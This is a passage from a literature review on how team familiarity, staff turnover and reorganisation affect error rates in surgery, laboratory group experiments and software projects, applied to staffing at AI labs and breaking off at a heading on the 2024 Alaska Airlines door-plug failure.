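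The benefits of training may also fade, as they did for pilots. At one American hospital, the complication rate fell from 20.2% to 11.0% nine months after a training programme began, then rose to 13% a year later, when support for it had ended.

### Why regular teams might only look safer

A familiar team's patients may do better because they were less ill or had simpler operations. *Comment on "The influence of familiarity between the surgeon and their assistant"* (Sheng, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to the French study, and the Sheffield data show how strong the effect can be. Patients of the more familiar teams stayed in hospital for an average of 1.9 days, compared with 5.3 days for the others. But the more familiar teams did 59% of the prostate removals, after which patients stayed for an average of 1.2 days, and only 12% of the bladder removals, after which the average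 stay was 10.2 days.

The mix of operations alone can account for most of that gap. If every patient had stayed the average time for their type of operation, the more familiar teams' patients would still have stayed about 2.2 days and the others about 5.1. Once Roberts and colleagues adjusted for the type of operation and other differences, familiarity no longer predicted shorter stays or fewer readmissions. They think a larger study might find an effect.

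A simple comparison can also understate the benefit of familiarity if hospitals give their hardest cases to their most established teams. *Impact of Greater Surgeon–Anaesthetist Familiarity on Post-Operative Outcomes* covers ten years of operations at a British cancer centre, where regular pairs tended to take on more of the higher-risk patients without a significant rise in deaths. A lab might likewise give its most difficult safety tests to people who have worked together for years, in which case its best teams could report the most problems.

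Differences between hospitals could also make stable teams and good results go together, even if neither caused the other. A specialised centre sees more patients of one kind, so the same people operate together more often, and it may also have better equipment and intensive care. The Ontario researchers adjusted for the type of hospital and its number of operations, which should remove some of this effect, but not differences in quality between hospitals of similar size. Lakha and colleagues avoided this problem by studying a single centre. Even within one centre, an emergency can bring together whoever is on duty, and emergency patients are more likely to die. Adjusting for patients' risks corrects for this only as far as the records describe those risks.

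Finally, the way teams are chosen can distort the apparent effect of familiarity. *Estimating the effect of familiarity in surgical teams on procedure time* (Tuzcuoglu, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chicago hospital where a nurse manager assigns nurses to operations by hand, using her knowledge of the staff. If she gives a surgeon's longest operations to the nurse who knows that surgeon best, familiarity will seem to slow teams down, whereas pairing the quickest nurses with the busiest surgeons will make it seem to speed them up.

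Tuzcuoglu and colleagues analyzed 33,374 operations and tried to avoid mistaking the speed of individual staff for an effect of familiarity. They gave every surgeon and nurse a separate baseline in the statistical model. In some versions they also gave each surgeon-nurse pair its own baseline, which in effect compares the pair with itself at times when the two had worked together more or less often. A rise of one standard deviation in familiarity between the surgeon and the scrub nurse, who hands over the instruments, shortened operations by 1.9 to 3.7 minutes.

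This is probably the most careful estimate of the effect on time, and it is small. But the researchers excluded pairs with fewer than five operations together, so they couldn't measure what happens when complete strangers work together. They also left out anaesthesiologists because they thought the role usually needs little collaboration, though Hallet concluded the opposite. And the estimate is causal only if they are right about how the manager makes her choices.

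### What a convincing study would need

A hospital in Bern pairs each senior surgeon with a junior but fully qualified one for six months, then forms new pairs. This rotation happens to come close to the best kind of study, in which something unrelated to the patients decides which teams are familiar. *Impact of Team Familiarity in the Operating Room on Surgical Complications* (Kurmann, Keller and colleagues, 2014) compared 59 patients from the pairs' first month with 58 from their last. Complications fell from 54.2% to 34.5%, even though operations did not get shorter. The whole improvement was in milder complications, mainly wound infections. Severe ones rose from 15.3% to 19.0%, a difference that could easily be chance.

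The Bern system is unusually relevant because it resembles a lab that reorganises twice a year without losing anyone. But by the last month, the junior surgeons had gained five months of practice as well as a familiar partner. The patients also differed: 22% of those in the first month had diabetes, which raises the risk of infection, compared with 10% in the last month. With so few patients, small imbalances like this can affect the results.

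Emergencies offer another way to compare teams, because no one can choose a team in advance for a patient who arrives unexpectedly. Tuzcuoglu and colleagues point to a 2021 study by Chen that used emergency admissions to compare teams of doctors with more and less shared experience, but they could not do the same because no variation in their own data was as close to random.

A randomised trial could go further by swapping partners. Suppose that surgeon A usually works with anaesthesiologist X, and surgeon B with Y. The hospital first fixes each surgeon's list of patients, then tosses a coin each day to decide whether the two anaesthesiologists change places. If r is the rate of major complications for each pairing, the average effect of unfamiliarity is

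½ [(r_AY + r_BX) − (r_AX + r_BY)].

Each of the four doctors appears once in each inner bracket, so differences in individual skill cancel out, as long as they simply add to or subtract from the complication rate. The people judging whether a patient had a complication should not know which pair treated the patient. It would be better to form the regular pairs at random and let them work together for a few months before the trial starts, because doctors who chose each other may get on unusually well. The hospital would need many anaesthesiologists, because with only a few, the doctors in the unfamiliar pairs would soon get to know each other.

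The main obstacle to a trial is the number of patients it would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two rates that average p, a trial needs roughly 16p(1 − p)/d² patients in each group. Detecting a fall in major complications from 20% to 18% would take about 6,200 patients per group. Detecting the difference in death rates found in the Medicare study, 3.1% against 2.8%, would take about 51,000 per group. A real trial would need more than these figures, because patients of the same surgeon tend to have similar results and so each adds less information than an unrelated patient would.

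Keeping pairs together might also do harm that such a trial would miss. In a commentary on the Ontario study that Danford quotes, Jasmine Hwang and Rachel Kelz warn that consistent pairings "could threaten physician readiness to work with unfamiliar partners." Hallet has started to look into whether anaesthesiologists who specialise lose practice in other kinds of surgery. Her early results suggest that those who do many liver and pancreas operations do just as many operations of other kinds. That addresses their individual skill, but not how well they would cope with a surgeon they had never met.

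## Experiments on groups that lose or swap members

Randomly swapping surgical partners would take thousands of patients, but psychologists can run a similar experiment with students and radio kits. Because the researchers decide who works with whom, stable groups can't do better merely because they attracted better people or easier work. These experiments also reveal more about why familiarity helps than the studies of pilots and surgeons do. In most of them, researchers trace the benefit to transactive memory, a group's shared sense of who knows what.

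### How transactive memory forms and how researchers measure it

People who have just met have to guess at each other's strengths. Lewis and Herndon cite research in which pairs based these guesses on gender stereotypes and divided the work accordingly. With experience, people correct their guesses. Each can then leave some subjects to the other and learn their own in more depth, which gives both more reason to rely on each other.

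*The Influence of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory Systems* (Kush, 2016) describes an experiment in which Moreland and Myaskovsky gave group members information about one another's expertise. These groups performed a small assembly task as well as groups that had trained together. This result is encouraging for a lab that wants to write down who knows what, although testing an AI model involves far more skills than the assembly task did.

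Researchers often can't measure transactive memory directly, so they look for three signs of it: members specialise in different parts of the job, trust each other's expertise and coordinate smoothly. Judges can rate these signs from video, or members can fill in a questionnaire with five statements on each, scored from 1 to 5, for a total between 15 and 75. Lewis and Herndon warn against relying on any one sign. Strangers with a good checklist may also coordinate smoothly, as airline pilots do.

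In the radio experiments, the judges treated less criticism of a teammate's work as a sign of trust, and so of strong transactive memory. That is reasonable if the teammate is usually right. But human checking depends on criticism, and a group could score well because its members have stopped questioning one another. For safety, the number of errors a group makes is better evidence than its score.

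### Training together or alone

In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) had 90 business students work in same-sex groups of three to build the AM half of a radio from a kit. The students had to insert dozens of components into the right holes in a circuit board and wire them together.

Moreland, Argote and Krishnan (1998), in *Training People to Work in Groups*, set out the procedure:

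1. An experimenter demonstrated the assembly for about 15 minutes. Students then had up to 30 minutes to practise and learned what they had got wrong. Half of the groups practised together on one radio. The other students practised alone.
2. A week later, every student worked in a group. Those who had practised together stayed together, while those who had practised alone met their new teammates.
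3. Each group had seven minutes to write down everything it remembered about the procedure. It then had up to 30 minutes to build a radio without looking at those notes or asking for help. The best groups won cash prizes.

Groups that had trained together remembered more and made about 60% fewer errors, but they were no faster. In surgery, by contrast, familiarity had a clearer effect on speed than on harm.

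Two judges, one of whom did not know what the researchers expected, rated videos of the groups for the three signs of transactive memory. Groups that had trained together scored higher on all three. The researchers then tested whether transactive memory explained the difference in errors. Training together predicted fewer errors, but its effect was no longer significant once they added the transactive memory score to the statistical model.

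This kind of analysis can't prove the explanation, because nobody assigned groups a transactive memory score at random. The judges might have rated a group as more coordinated and trusting because it was building its radio well. Students who had trained together had also got past the awkwardness of a first meeting, and they had practised working in a group, which might help in any group.

### What reshuffling takes away

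Moreland and colleagues designed their next experiment, with 186 students, to rule out those two advantages. They repeated the original conditions and added two more. In one, students trained alone and then did a team-building exercise with their future teammates, in which they wrote a quiz for choosing student mentors. In the other, students trained in a group, but at the end of the session the experimenters told them they would move to new groups in which nobody had trained together.

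| Condition | Had built a radio in a group | Had met their final teammates | Had seen those teammates build a radio | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | No | No | No | High |
| Trained alone, then team-building | No | Yes | No | High |
| Trained in a group, then reshuffled | Yes | No | No | High |
| Trained and tested in the same group | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 50% lower |

Reshuffled students had received the same training as those who stayed together, including practice in dividing the work, settling disagreements and helping each other. They brought those skills to their new groups, but could no longer use what they had learned about particular teammates, who were now in other groups. If general teamwork skill had caused the improvement, the reshuffled groups should have kept much of it, but they did no better than groups whose members had trained alone.

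The judges found no significant difference in motivation between the conditions, so there was no clear sign that news of the move had discouraged the reshuffled students. Team-building made students feel more like a group, and they said "we" more often, but it didn't reduce their errors.

The "no better" result is less certain than it sounds, because 186 students make only 62 groups, or about 15 per condition. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit from general teamwork skill. In *The effects of team-skills training on transactive memory and performance*, Prichard and Ashleigh (2007) found that teams trained in problem-solving, goal-setting, relationships and dividing up roles had stronger transactive memory and performed better than untrained teams. They taught these skills deliberately, whereas the reshuffled students had only half an hour to pick them up. General skill may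 therefore help people form a new transactive memory faster, even if it can't replace one they have lost.

In a third experiment, with 78 students, Moreland and colleagues tested whether training together teaches people about each other. The students expected to build a radio as a group, but the experimenters had each work alone. Before they did, the students rated and ranked their teammates' skills. Those who had trained together described their teammates in more detail, agreed with each other more and predicted more accurately how well each teammate would do.

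Yet when working by themselves, students who had trained together did slightly worse on memory, speed and errors in building radios than students who had trained alone, though none of these differences was significant. A manager who tested each person individually would have seen no advantage from training together, even though groups that trained together had made about half as many errors in the earlier experiments.

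### Veterans who keep to an old plan

The reshuffled radio groups lost the benefit of training together, but they did no worse than new groups. Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues (2007), in *Group cognition, membership change, and performance*, found that keeping some of the original members can be worse than keeping none. In their assembly experiment, groups that had replaced one member did worse than both intact groups and groups made up entirely of new teammates.

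The veterans had kept the division of labour from their old group. They expected the newcomer to do whatever the departed member had done and tended to ignore what the newcomer could offer. Strangers had no old plan, so they had to work out who should do what. Lewis and Herndon, two of the original researchers, emphasise that the problem was how members used their knowledge, not gaps in that knowledge.

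The researchers also coached some of the groups with a replaced member to pause and think about what the group now knew. According to Lewis and Herndon, these groups outperformed those that had kept all their members. Kush, summarizing the study, says only that turnover no longer had a negative effect with this coaching.

If this result holds outside the laboratory, a growing lab could take a simple precaution. Whenever someone joins or leaves a team that runs safety tests, the team could reconsider who should do each task. The lab also couldn't assume that a few veterans in each team would keep the old knowledge usable, because they may be the people most confident in a division of work that no longer fits.

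Kush's own experiment is a reason not to rely too heavily on this finding. He had 68 three-person groups build an electrical circuit from 30 parts. Half of the groups trained together, and half of the groups later had one member replaced by someone who had trained alone. Again, training together reduced errors, by 2.7 on average, even though those groups had interacted for only 25 minutes before the final task, compared with 12 minutes for the others. But replacing a member had no significant effect on errors or transactive memory.

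Among groups that had lost a member and had weak transactive memory, Kush did find fewer errors when a member reported having changed roles. This fits the idea that sticking to old roles causes the damage when someone leaves. However, Kush did not assign the role changes, and he found this pattern by splitting an already small sample several ways. In stable groups with weak transactive memory, role changes were associated with more errors, so rearranging a team that hasn't lost anyone may do harm.

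### Groups with a hub

If newcomers struggle to work out how a group operates, a simpler way of operating should help. Argote, Aven and Kush (2018) tested this with 109 four-person groups in *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*. In some groups, all members could message each other. In the others, three members could message only the fourth, who acted as a hub.

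The members sat in separate rooms and communicated only by text. They used a visual programming tool to build a small program that would sort news articles by date, remove duplicates and let a user search by keyword. Each member had received information about a different part of the tool, without being told that the others lacked it. The groups practiced for 30 minutes, and then the researchers replaced one randomly chosen member in some groups with a newcomer. Each group then had 30 minutes to build the program.

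The published coefficients and averages imply roughly these numbers of errors per group:

| Who could talk to whom | Same members throughout | One member replaced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone to everyone | 2.1 | 2.9 | +0.7 |
| Only through a hub | 2.8 | 1.2 | −1.6 |

Turnover seems to have hurt groups in which everyone talked to everyone and helped groups with a hub. The two effects differ by 2.31 errors, with a standard error of 1.13, which is barely statistically significant. Chance could easily explain the harm alone, an increase of 0.72 errors with a standard error of 0.86. The evidence for improvement in the hub groups is stronger, at about 2.2 times its standard error.

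The results were similar in a five-minute task that followed, in which groups proposed new features for their program. After turnover, groups in which everyone could talk produced about 1.3 fewer usable ideas, and hub groups produced about 1.4 more. Transactive memory scores fell from 55.1 to 52.4 in groups in which everyone could talk and rose from 50.9 to 52.9 in hub groups.

Argote and colleagues attribute this to how easily a newcomer can see what to do. A group in which everyone talks to everyone develops unspoken habits suited to its original members. In one such group, a veteran dismissed the newcomer's work as random without asking about it. In a hub group, it is obvious that members should send what they know to the person in the middle. When one newcomer took over as the hub, a teammate soon explained that the job was to pass messages between the others.

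Hub groups also sent more messages per channel, and a much larger share of their messages went to the newcomer. The per-channel count slightly favors hub groups, because a hub group of four has three channels and the other kind has six. The share going to the newcomer is more informative, and among groups that had lost a member, those whose veterans wrote more to the newcomer also had stronger transactive memory.

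There are two reasons to be cautious about using this result to justify routing a safety team's work through one person. First, hub groups had significantly weaker transactive memory while membership stayed the same, so the arrangement has a drawback even when nobody leaves. Second, Kush notes that a hub can become overloaded when the work is complex. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible channels if everyone talks to everyone, and n − 1 if everything goes through a hub. For a team of 20, a hub reduces the number of channels from 190 to 19, but one person has to handle all 19.

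It also made no difference whether the hub or another member left; groups averaged 1.2 errors in both cases. This probably wouldn't hold in a real lab, because the researchers chose the hub at random and gave each newcomer the same special information as the person who had left. In a lab, people usually become the one everyone consults because of what they know, and they take much of that knowledge with them when they leave. So the experiment measures the harm from disrupting a group but leaves out most of the harm from losing an expert.

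### When newcomers help and old teams decline

The hub groups improved after a change of members, and Argote and colleagues cite a 1966 study by Wells and Pelz in which turnover also improved the performance of groups of scientists. They think newcomers are most likely to help with creative work, where a new idea is valuable even if the person who has it is still learning the job.

Arrow and McGrath (1993), in *Membership Matters*, followed 22 groups of three to five people over time. They sent a temporary "guest" into some groups, and others changed when members were absent. Groups with changing membership did better on a task that required them to reflect on how they worked together, but no better on other kinds of tasks. A guest or an absence may prompt people to notice habits they otherwise take for granted. Lewis and colleagues achieved roughly the same effect by asking veterans to reflect.

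Noticing bad habits is valuable in safety work. A newcomer who asks why a team runs a test a certain way might reveal that nobody has a good reason. But a team can get that benefit from an occasional guest or an outside reviewer without replacing its members.

The most serious challenge to the case for stability comes from real research teams. *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance* (Katz, 1980) studied 50 research and development groups and measured the average time their members had worked together. Long-established groups communicated less with important sources of information inside and outside their organisation. In the version published in 1982, Katz reported that this isolation harmed their technical performance. The isolation depended more on how long the group's members had been together than on how long each engineer had been on the project.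 *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Member Responses* (Katz, 1983) treated stable teams that still performed well as exceptions that needed explaining.

Katz did not decide which groups stayed together, so some may have been stable because their work was routine or because other teams didn't want their members. Still, his explanation is plausible, because people who know each other's views may stop looking for new ones. Lewis and Herndon cite a similar argument by Skilton and Dooley, that repeated collaboration makes people share less information and settle too quickly on a poor solution. A safety team that stopped following outside research could keep running the same tests long after models had learned to get around them.

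These findings are compatible with the radio experiments because the two concern very different lengths of time. The students were tested only a week after training, while Katz was concerned with teams that had worked together for years. Familiarity could help a great deal at first and do harm much later. A fast-growing lab has more reason to worry about the early stage, because if it doubles in size every year, at most one employee in eight has been there for three years, even if nobody leaves. The risk of isolation is greater for a small group of founders or senior staff who have stayed together while the lab grew around them.

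Li and van Knippenberg (2021), in *The Team Causes and Consequences of Team Membership Change*, reviewed 133 studies published since 1948 and found similar timing. A change of members first disrupts a team's transactive memory, coordination and relationships, but performance can improve once the team has adapted. Whether it improves depends on how many people change, how much the work requires members to communicate, how adaptable members are, and whether the newcomers bring better skills. *Team Membership Change "Events"*, a review of 20 years of research, likewise concludes that the effect depends on how novel, disruptive and critical the change is for the team.

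For an AI lab, the important question is whether teams have time to adapt before the next change. A team of ten that doubles over a year and replaces one member who leaves takes in 11 newcomers, or nearly one a month. If they arrive at even intervals and the team needs six weeks to adjust to each, it never finishes adjusting. If they all arrive in January, the disruption is greater, but the team has the rest of the year to recover and benefit from what they bring. The six weeks is an assumption, because nobody has measured how long a team at an AI lab needs.

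Li and van Knippenberg also found that bad experiences in a team lead people to leave and make it harder for newcomers to join. In studies of real workplaces, troubled teams may therefore have both more departures and more mistakes, even if the departures cause none of the mistakes. The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers chose who left.

### From student groups to AI labs

The laboratory groups differ from teams at an AI lab, most obviously in size, in ways that could make the results either too large or too small. Replacing one person in a group of n changes n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 working pairs, a fraction of 2/n. That is 67% of the pairs in a group of three, 50% in a group of four and 20% in a team of ten. A single departure from a larger team should therefore do less damage than it did in Lewis and colleagues' experiment, though a broad reorganisation could do just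 as much.

The tasks were also short. Colleagues who have trained and tested models together for a year know far more about each other than students who have practiced together for half an hour, so breaking up their team could do more harm. But they would also have months to rebuild what they had lost, rather than the students' single session.

Most participants were students whose only reason to wire a radio well was a small prize. Professionals may try harder to find out what a new colleague can do. Lewis and Herndon mention emergency response groups that coordinate well despite changing membership and few of the usual signs of transactive memory. People with strong motivation and relevant training can apparently coordinate without much shared history, at least in some kinds of work.

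The radio experiments also removed written instructions. Groups had to build the radios from memory, without even the notes they had just made. That makes sense in a study of memory, but it excludes the main way an organisation protects itself against turnover. An engineer who joins a new team at an AI lab can read its code, its records of past experiments and its old discussions. The finding that people learn something useful about particular teammates probably applies to such a lab, but the 50% to 60% reduction in errors probably does not. A more relevant experiment would repeat the reshuffling and give half the groups a manual. If the manual eliminated most of the extra errors, good documentation could make up for much of what a reorganisation disrupts, at least for work that a manual can describe.

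## Software defects after departures and reorganisations

Software development comes close to that experiment because a program is a written record of the work. A developer who inherits one can read the code, look up who last changed each line and run tests that fail if something breaks. If good records made up for lost colleagues, turnover and reorganisations should do little harm here. Software is also the closest of these fields to an AI lab's daily work, much of which is writing and running code.

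### Familiar teams at Wipro

Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009), in *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, studied Wipro, a software services firm in Bangalore where teams often form for one project and then break up. They used personnel records to trace who had worked with whom across 1,004 projects and 11,376 employees. They defined a team's familiarity as the average number of projects, across all pairs of members, that the two people had worked on together in the previous three years.

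*The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (Huckman and Staats, 2013) reports that a 50% increase in team familiarity was associated with 19% fewer defects and 30% smaller deviations from budget. Familiarity is the average number of earlier projects shared by each pair of team members. A team of four has six pairs. If three of those pairs have each shared one project and a fourth has shared three, the team's familiarity is 6/6, or 1. Three more shared projects would raise it by 50%.

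Familiarity also predicted performance better than the individual experience of team members or project managers did. Years at the firm had no consistent relationship with performance, though years in a particular role did. This makes sense, because someone can spend years at a firm without doing this kind of job or getting to know these colleagues. Huckman and Staats think familiar teams do better partly because members have learned when and how to communicate and who knows what.

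Wipro did not assign people to teams at random. For example, a satisfied client may ask for the same people on its next project, and they would then know both the client's software and each other. *Familiarity, Complexity, and Team Performance in Geographically Distributed Software Development* suggests that each kind of knowledge can partly replace the other, since knowing the task helps most when team members don't know each other well, and vice versa. A lab that moves people to new teams but keeps them on the same kind of work should therefore lose less than one that changes both.

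Huckman and Staats add that much of the evidence on familiarity comes from fairly routine work, and that familiarity may matter less in research and development. Running an established safety test probably resembles the work at Wipro more than inventing a new test does.

### People leaving

In 2010 Audris Mockus examined what predicted customer-reported defects in a large telephone-switching project at Avaya. Aranda (2011) reports in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* that code was more likely to have such defects if people had recently left the organisation. Mockus's measures of organisational change explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was, although its technical complexity mattered more. Those measures cover several kinds of change, so the share due to departures alone is unclear.

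Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, repeated the analysis on Google's Chrome browser and got the opposite result. Parts of Chrome with many co-owners had more defects and more people joining and leaving, so the researchers divided the numbers of joiners and leavers by the number of co-owners. After that adjustment, departures and arrivals were associated with fewer defects.

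This result counts somewhat against the idea that turnover harms quality, especially as Chrome's team was growing rapidly, like an AI lab's. The adjustment may explain part of the result, because one departure is a much larger share of a two-person group than of a group of 30, and code with few owners tends to have fewer defects anyway. The researchers also controlled for the number of co-owners, which should remove much of this distortion, but perhaps not all.

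The circumstances also differed. Avaya was experimenting with outsourcing at the time, and layoffs were common. People who lose their jobs may have little time or desire to hand over their work, and those who remain may be distracted. Someone who leaves a growing project by choice can more easily prepare a successor. If this explains the difference, how people leave a lab matters as well as how many leave.

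A study of Microsoft's Windows Vista used a much larger sample, but provides less evidence about departures themselves. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) analysed 3,404 binaries (the compiled files that make up the system), containing more than 50 million lines of code. For each binary, they calculated eight measures of how Microsoft had organised the work. One was the number of engineers who had worked on the binary and left the company before Vista's release. Others included the number who were still there, how often engineers had edited the code and how widely the work was spread across departments.

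The researchers used these measures to predict which binaries would be prone to failure in the six months after release. They fitted the model on two thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits. On average, 87% of the binaries that the model flagged were failure-prone (its precision), and it flagged 84% of all the failure-prone binaries (its recall). They also compared it with models built from more traditional measures, this time across all the binaries:

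| What the model used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation of the work | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of change to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code that tests exercised | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

Good prediction doesn't show that the organisation caused the failures. A difficult binary may attract more engineers and more edits because it keeps breaking, and when more people have worked on a binary, more of them are likely to have left. All eight measures improved the model, but Nagappan and colleagues did not report how much the count of former engineers improved it.

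In their data, an average of 31 engineers worked on each Vista binary that had also shipped in an earlier version of Windows. Of these, 17 had contributed code to earlier versions, but only two had worked on the same binary in the previous release, Windows Server 2003. A manager who counted Windows veterans would have overestimated how many engineers knew the recent history of the code they were working on.

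### People arriving

Newcomers did not seem to increase defects at Avaya, perhaps because managers gave them simple tasks at first. In open-source projects, by contrast, outsiders can choose what to work on. Foucault, Palyart and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, studied five open-source projects, including Rails and jQuery, which many websites use. They divided the projects into 184 modules, compared two successive six-month periods and identified 719 bug fixes by hand.

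Modules with more code written by newcomers from outside the project later needed more bug fixes for their size. The 95% confidence interval for this correlation excluded zero in three of the five projects. The work of people who then left the project had no clear relationship with bug fixes. Together, these results are the reverse of Mockus's pattern.

But modules where long-standing contributors did more work also needed more fixes, a correlation that was clear in four of the five projects. Modules that get more work may have more bugs regardless of who does it. Foucault and colleagues tried to separate the effect of newcomers from other factors such as module size, but their statistical models were too weak. Open-source projects also have far more turnover than any company could sustain. At least 80% of developers at any time were either newcomers or about to leave, and most newcomers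 never became regular contributors.

The most relevant evidence on growth comes from a five-year study of a Cisco networking product, *Does Adding Manpower Also Affect Quality?* (Meneely, Rotella and Williams, 2011). In any eight-month period, between 244 and 390 people changed the product's code, of whom 49 to 118 were new to the product. The study compared these numbers with how often the software failed per hour of customer use 4 to 12 months later.

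There were fewer failures after periods with many newcomers, but more after periods when the number of newcomers was rising from month to month. Meneely and colleagues think a team can get used to training three new people a month and plan for it, but has to keep changing its plans when the number rises. They recommend that a manager who needs 12 developers in three months hire four each month instead of two, then four, then six.

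A lab that doubles every year can't follow this advice. If it starts with 1,000 people, grows by the same percentage each month and loses nobody, it hires about 59 people in the first month and 112 in the twelfth. Hiring about 83 a month would also double it in the first year, but the same number a month would grow it by only 50% in the second.

The Cisco result is still only suggestive. The product improved over the five years while the team generally grew, so the apparent benefit of newcomers could be a coincidence of timing. The acceleration in hiring explained only 19% of the variation in failures by itself. Each monthly data point also used eight months of team records, so neighbouring points shared seven of those months and there were far fewer independent observations than data points.

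### People being moved

Mockus also found significantly lower quality close to an organisational change. This is the most direct evidence that a reorganisation can harm software, but it comes from one project at a company that was also cutting staff, and the effects of the reorganisation and the cuts are hard to separate.

Foucault and colleagues measured developers' movement between modules of the same project. Only one of their ten correlations between this movement and bug fixes had a confidence interval that excluded zero. Such moves are a poor proxy for a reorganisation that managers impose, because an open-source developer who switches modules has usually chosen to and can still answer questions about the old module.

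The Wipro study measured team familiarity, which reorganisations tend to reduce, but did not examine reorganisations themselves. Even a team that moves intact to a new manager may lose the benefit of its old manager's familiarity with its members. *Unpacking Team Familiarity*, which covers three years of projects at a large Indian software firm, reports that a manager's familiarity with the team and the members' familiarity with one another have different effects. It also reports that people gained more from having worked together in the same place than remotely.

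| Study | People leaving | People arriving | People being moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mockus, Avaya | More defects | No clear increase | More defects near an organisational change |
| Donadelli and colleagues, Chrome | Fewer defects | Fewer defects | Not reported |
| Foucault and colleagues, open source | No clear relationship | More bug fixes in three of five projects | No clear relationship |
| Meneely and colleagues, Cisco | Not measured | Fewer failures, but more when hiring accelerated | Not measured |

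Given these disagreements, turnover probably has no single effect on software quality. Departures seem to do the most harm where a company was cutting jobs, and arrivals where newcomers could choose their own work or where their numbers kept rising. There is less evidence on reorganisation, but the Wipro results and the radio experiments give good reason to expect some harm when it separates people who have worked together.

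### Code whose authors have gone

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, Rigby, Zhu and colleagues measured the code that departing developers left behind in Chrome and a project at Avaya. They used version history, which shows who last changed each line, and counted a file as abandoned when people who had left were responsible for at least 90% of its lines.

The Avaya project lost an average of 209 files this way each quarter, but the estimated average for the worst 5% of quarters was 797, or 3.8 times as many. That estimate comes from a curve fitted to only eight quarters of losses. Nassif and Robillard, in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, later applied the method to eight open-source projects, including Chrome's open-source version, and found ratios from 1.9 to 11.4. A project with a low average rate of departures can therefore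 still suffer an occasional severe loss.

However, the losses were usually smaller than if people had left at random, probably because developers who contribute most are less inclined to leave. This was true at both Avaya and Chrome, so it doesn't explain why the two projects' defect results differed.

Wilson (2021), a review also titled *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, reports that experienced colleagues took over much of the abandoned code. At Avaya, 81% of the developers who took over such code had at least a year's experience, compared with 54% at Chrome. Newcomers in their first three months adopted only 16% of the files at Chrome. Relying on experienced developers may be one way that software companies keep turnover from causing more defects. In a fast-growing lab, though, those developers would also have to train recruits and review their work.

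In seven of the eight projects that Nassif and Robillard studied, at least a quarter of abandoned files went two years or more without a new owner. Some of these files may have worked well enough that nobody needed to change them. Nassif and Robillard measured abandonment, not defects. They also assumed that only the last person to change a line understood it, so someone who had only reviewed the code, even for years, would count as knowing nothing about it.

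### When AI writes the code

That method also assumes that people understand the code they submit, which is less certain when AI writes it. Wheeler (2026) argues in *The Substrate Collapse* that AI has made all such measures invalid, including the truck factor, the number of people whose departure would cripple a project. When an AI agent writes a module and a developer approves it, the record may name the developer as author regardless of how carefully they read the code, so a company could believe that ten people understand a system when nobody does.

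Wheeler presents no new data, and "invalid" goes too far. A developer who has approved 50 changes to a module probably still knows more about it than one who has never opened it, so authorship should still have some value as evidence. Wheeler proposes testing the argument by checking whether teams that look safe by their truck factor, but do badly when asked to predict or explain their system's behaviour, have unexpected trouble resolving incidents.

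In *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, Cury and Avelino (2025) estimated how far AI-written code might distort one measure of expertise. They first measured how much ChatGPT-generated code developers had copied exactly into 2,094 source files that linked to the conversations. They then simulated the same rate of copying in 10% to 50% of each developer's files across 24 popular projects, removing the copied share from the lines credited to that developer. The results changed measurably in most scenarios.

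Their expertise score for one developer and one file is roughly

One formula estimates a developer's knowledge of a file as 5.28 + 0.23 ln(1 + lines added) + 0.36 (if the developer created the file) − 0.29 ln(lines in the file) − 0.19 ln(1 + days since the developer's last change).

If a developer has added 500 lines and AI wrote half of them, counting only the other 250 lowers the score by about 0.16, the same as if the time since the developer's last change had grown from 30 days to 70. The score falls so little because it depends on the logarithm of the number of lines. The developer also still gets full credit for creating the file and for changing it recently, even if AI did most of that work. The simulation may therefore understate the problem where agents write whole modules.

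Neither Wheeler nor Cury and Avelino tested whether turnover causes more defects when AI writes much of the code, as it does at AI labs. Turnover could cause fewer defects if a newcomer can ask an AI system to explain unfamiliar code, or more if the departing developer was the only person who had checked it.

### From software to training runs and safety tests

The Avaya and Wipro results suggest that code and its history don't fully replace the people who know the code, probably because the reasons behind a decision often go unrecorded. Labs keep similar records of their training and testing software, so those records probably have the same gap.

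Some of a lab's other work may be less well documented than its code. The reason for restarting a training run, or for dismissing a strange test score as noise, may exist only in a chat message or in someone's memory. Such judgements are also harder to test automatically than a function that should always return the same answer. Departures and reorganisations could therefore do more harm to this work than to software, unless the lab routinely records its reasons.

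A mistake in a safety test may also be harder to discover. Mockus and the Cisco researchers could count defects because customers reported them, but nobody complains about a falsely reassuring score on a safety test. Even with customers reporting failures, Meneely and colleagues found that faults in new code were discovered an average of about nine months after the code was introduced. A lab that releases a model every few months could finish several rounds of safety testing before the effects of a hiring surge or reorganisation became visible.

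## The Boeing door plug that blew out in 2024

A fault in an aircraft can also stay hidden for months. On 5 January 2024, about six minutes after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon, a door plug blew out of the side of the Boeing 737 MAX 9 at about 14,800 feet. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an extra emergency exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. The plane was about three months old, and PBS reports that the plug had been creeping upwards over the plane's previous 154 flights.

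The four bolts that should have kept the plug from moving up were all missing. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces this to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, where someone removed the bolts for a repair in September 2023 and nobody put them back. According to Boeing's engineers, either of the two lower bolts would have held the plug by itself, and so would the two upper bolts together. This redundancy protects against a broken bolt, but not against someone forgetting to reinstall all four.

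### From five rivets to a missing panel

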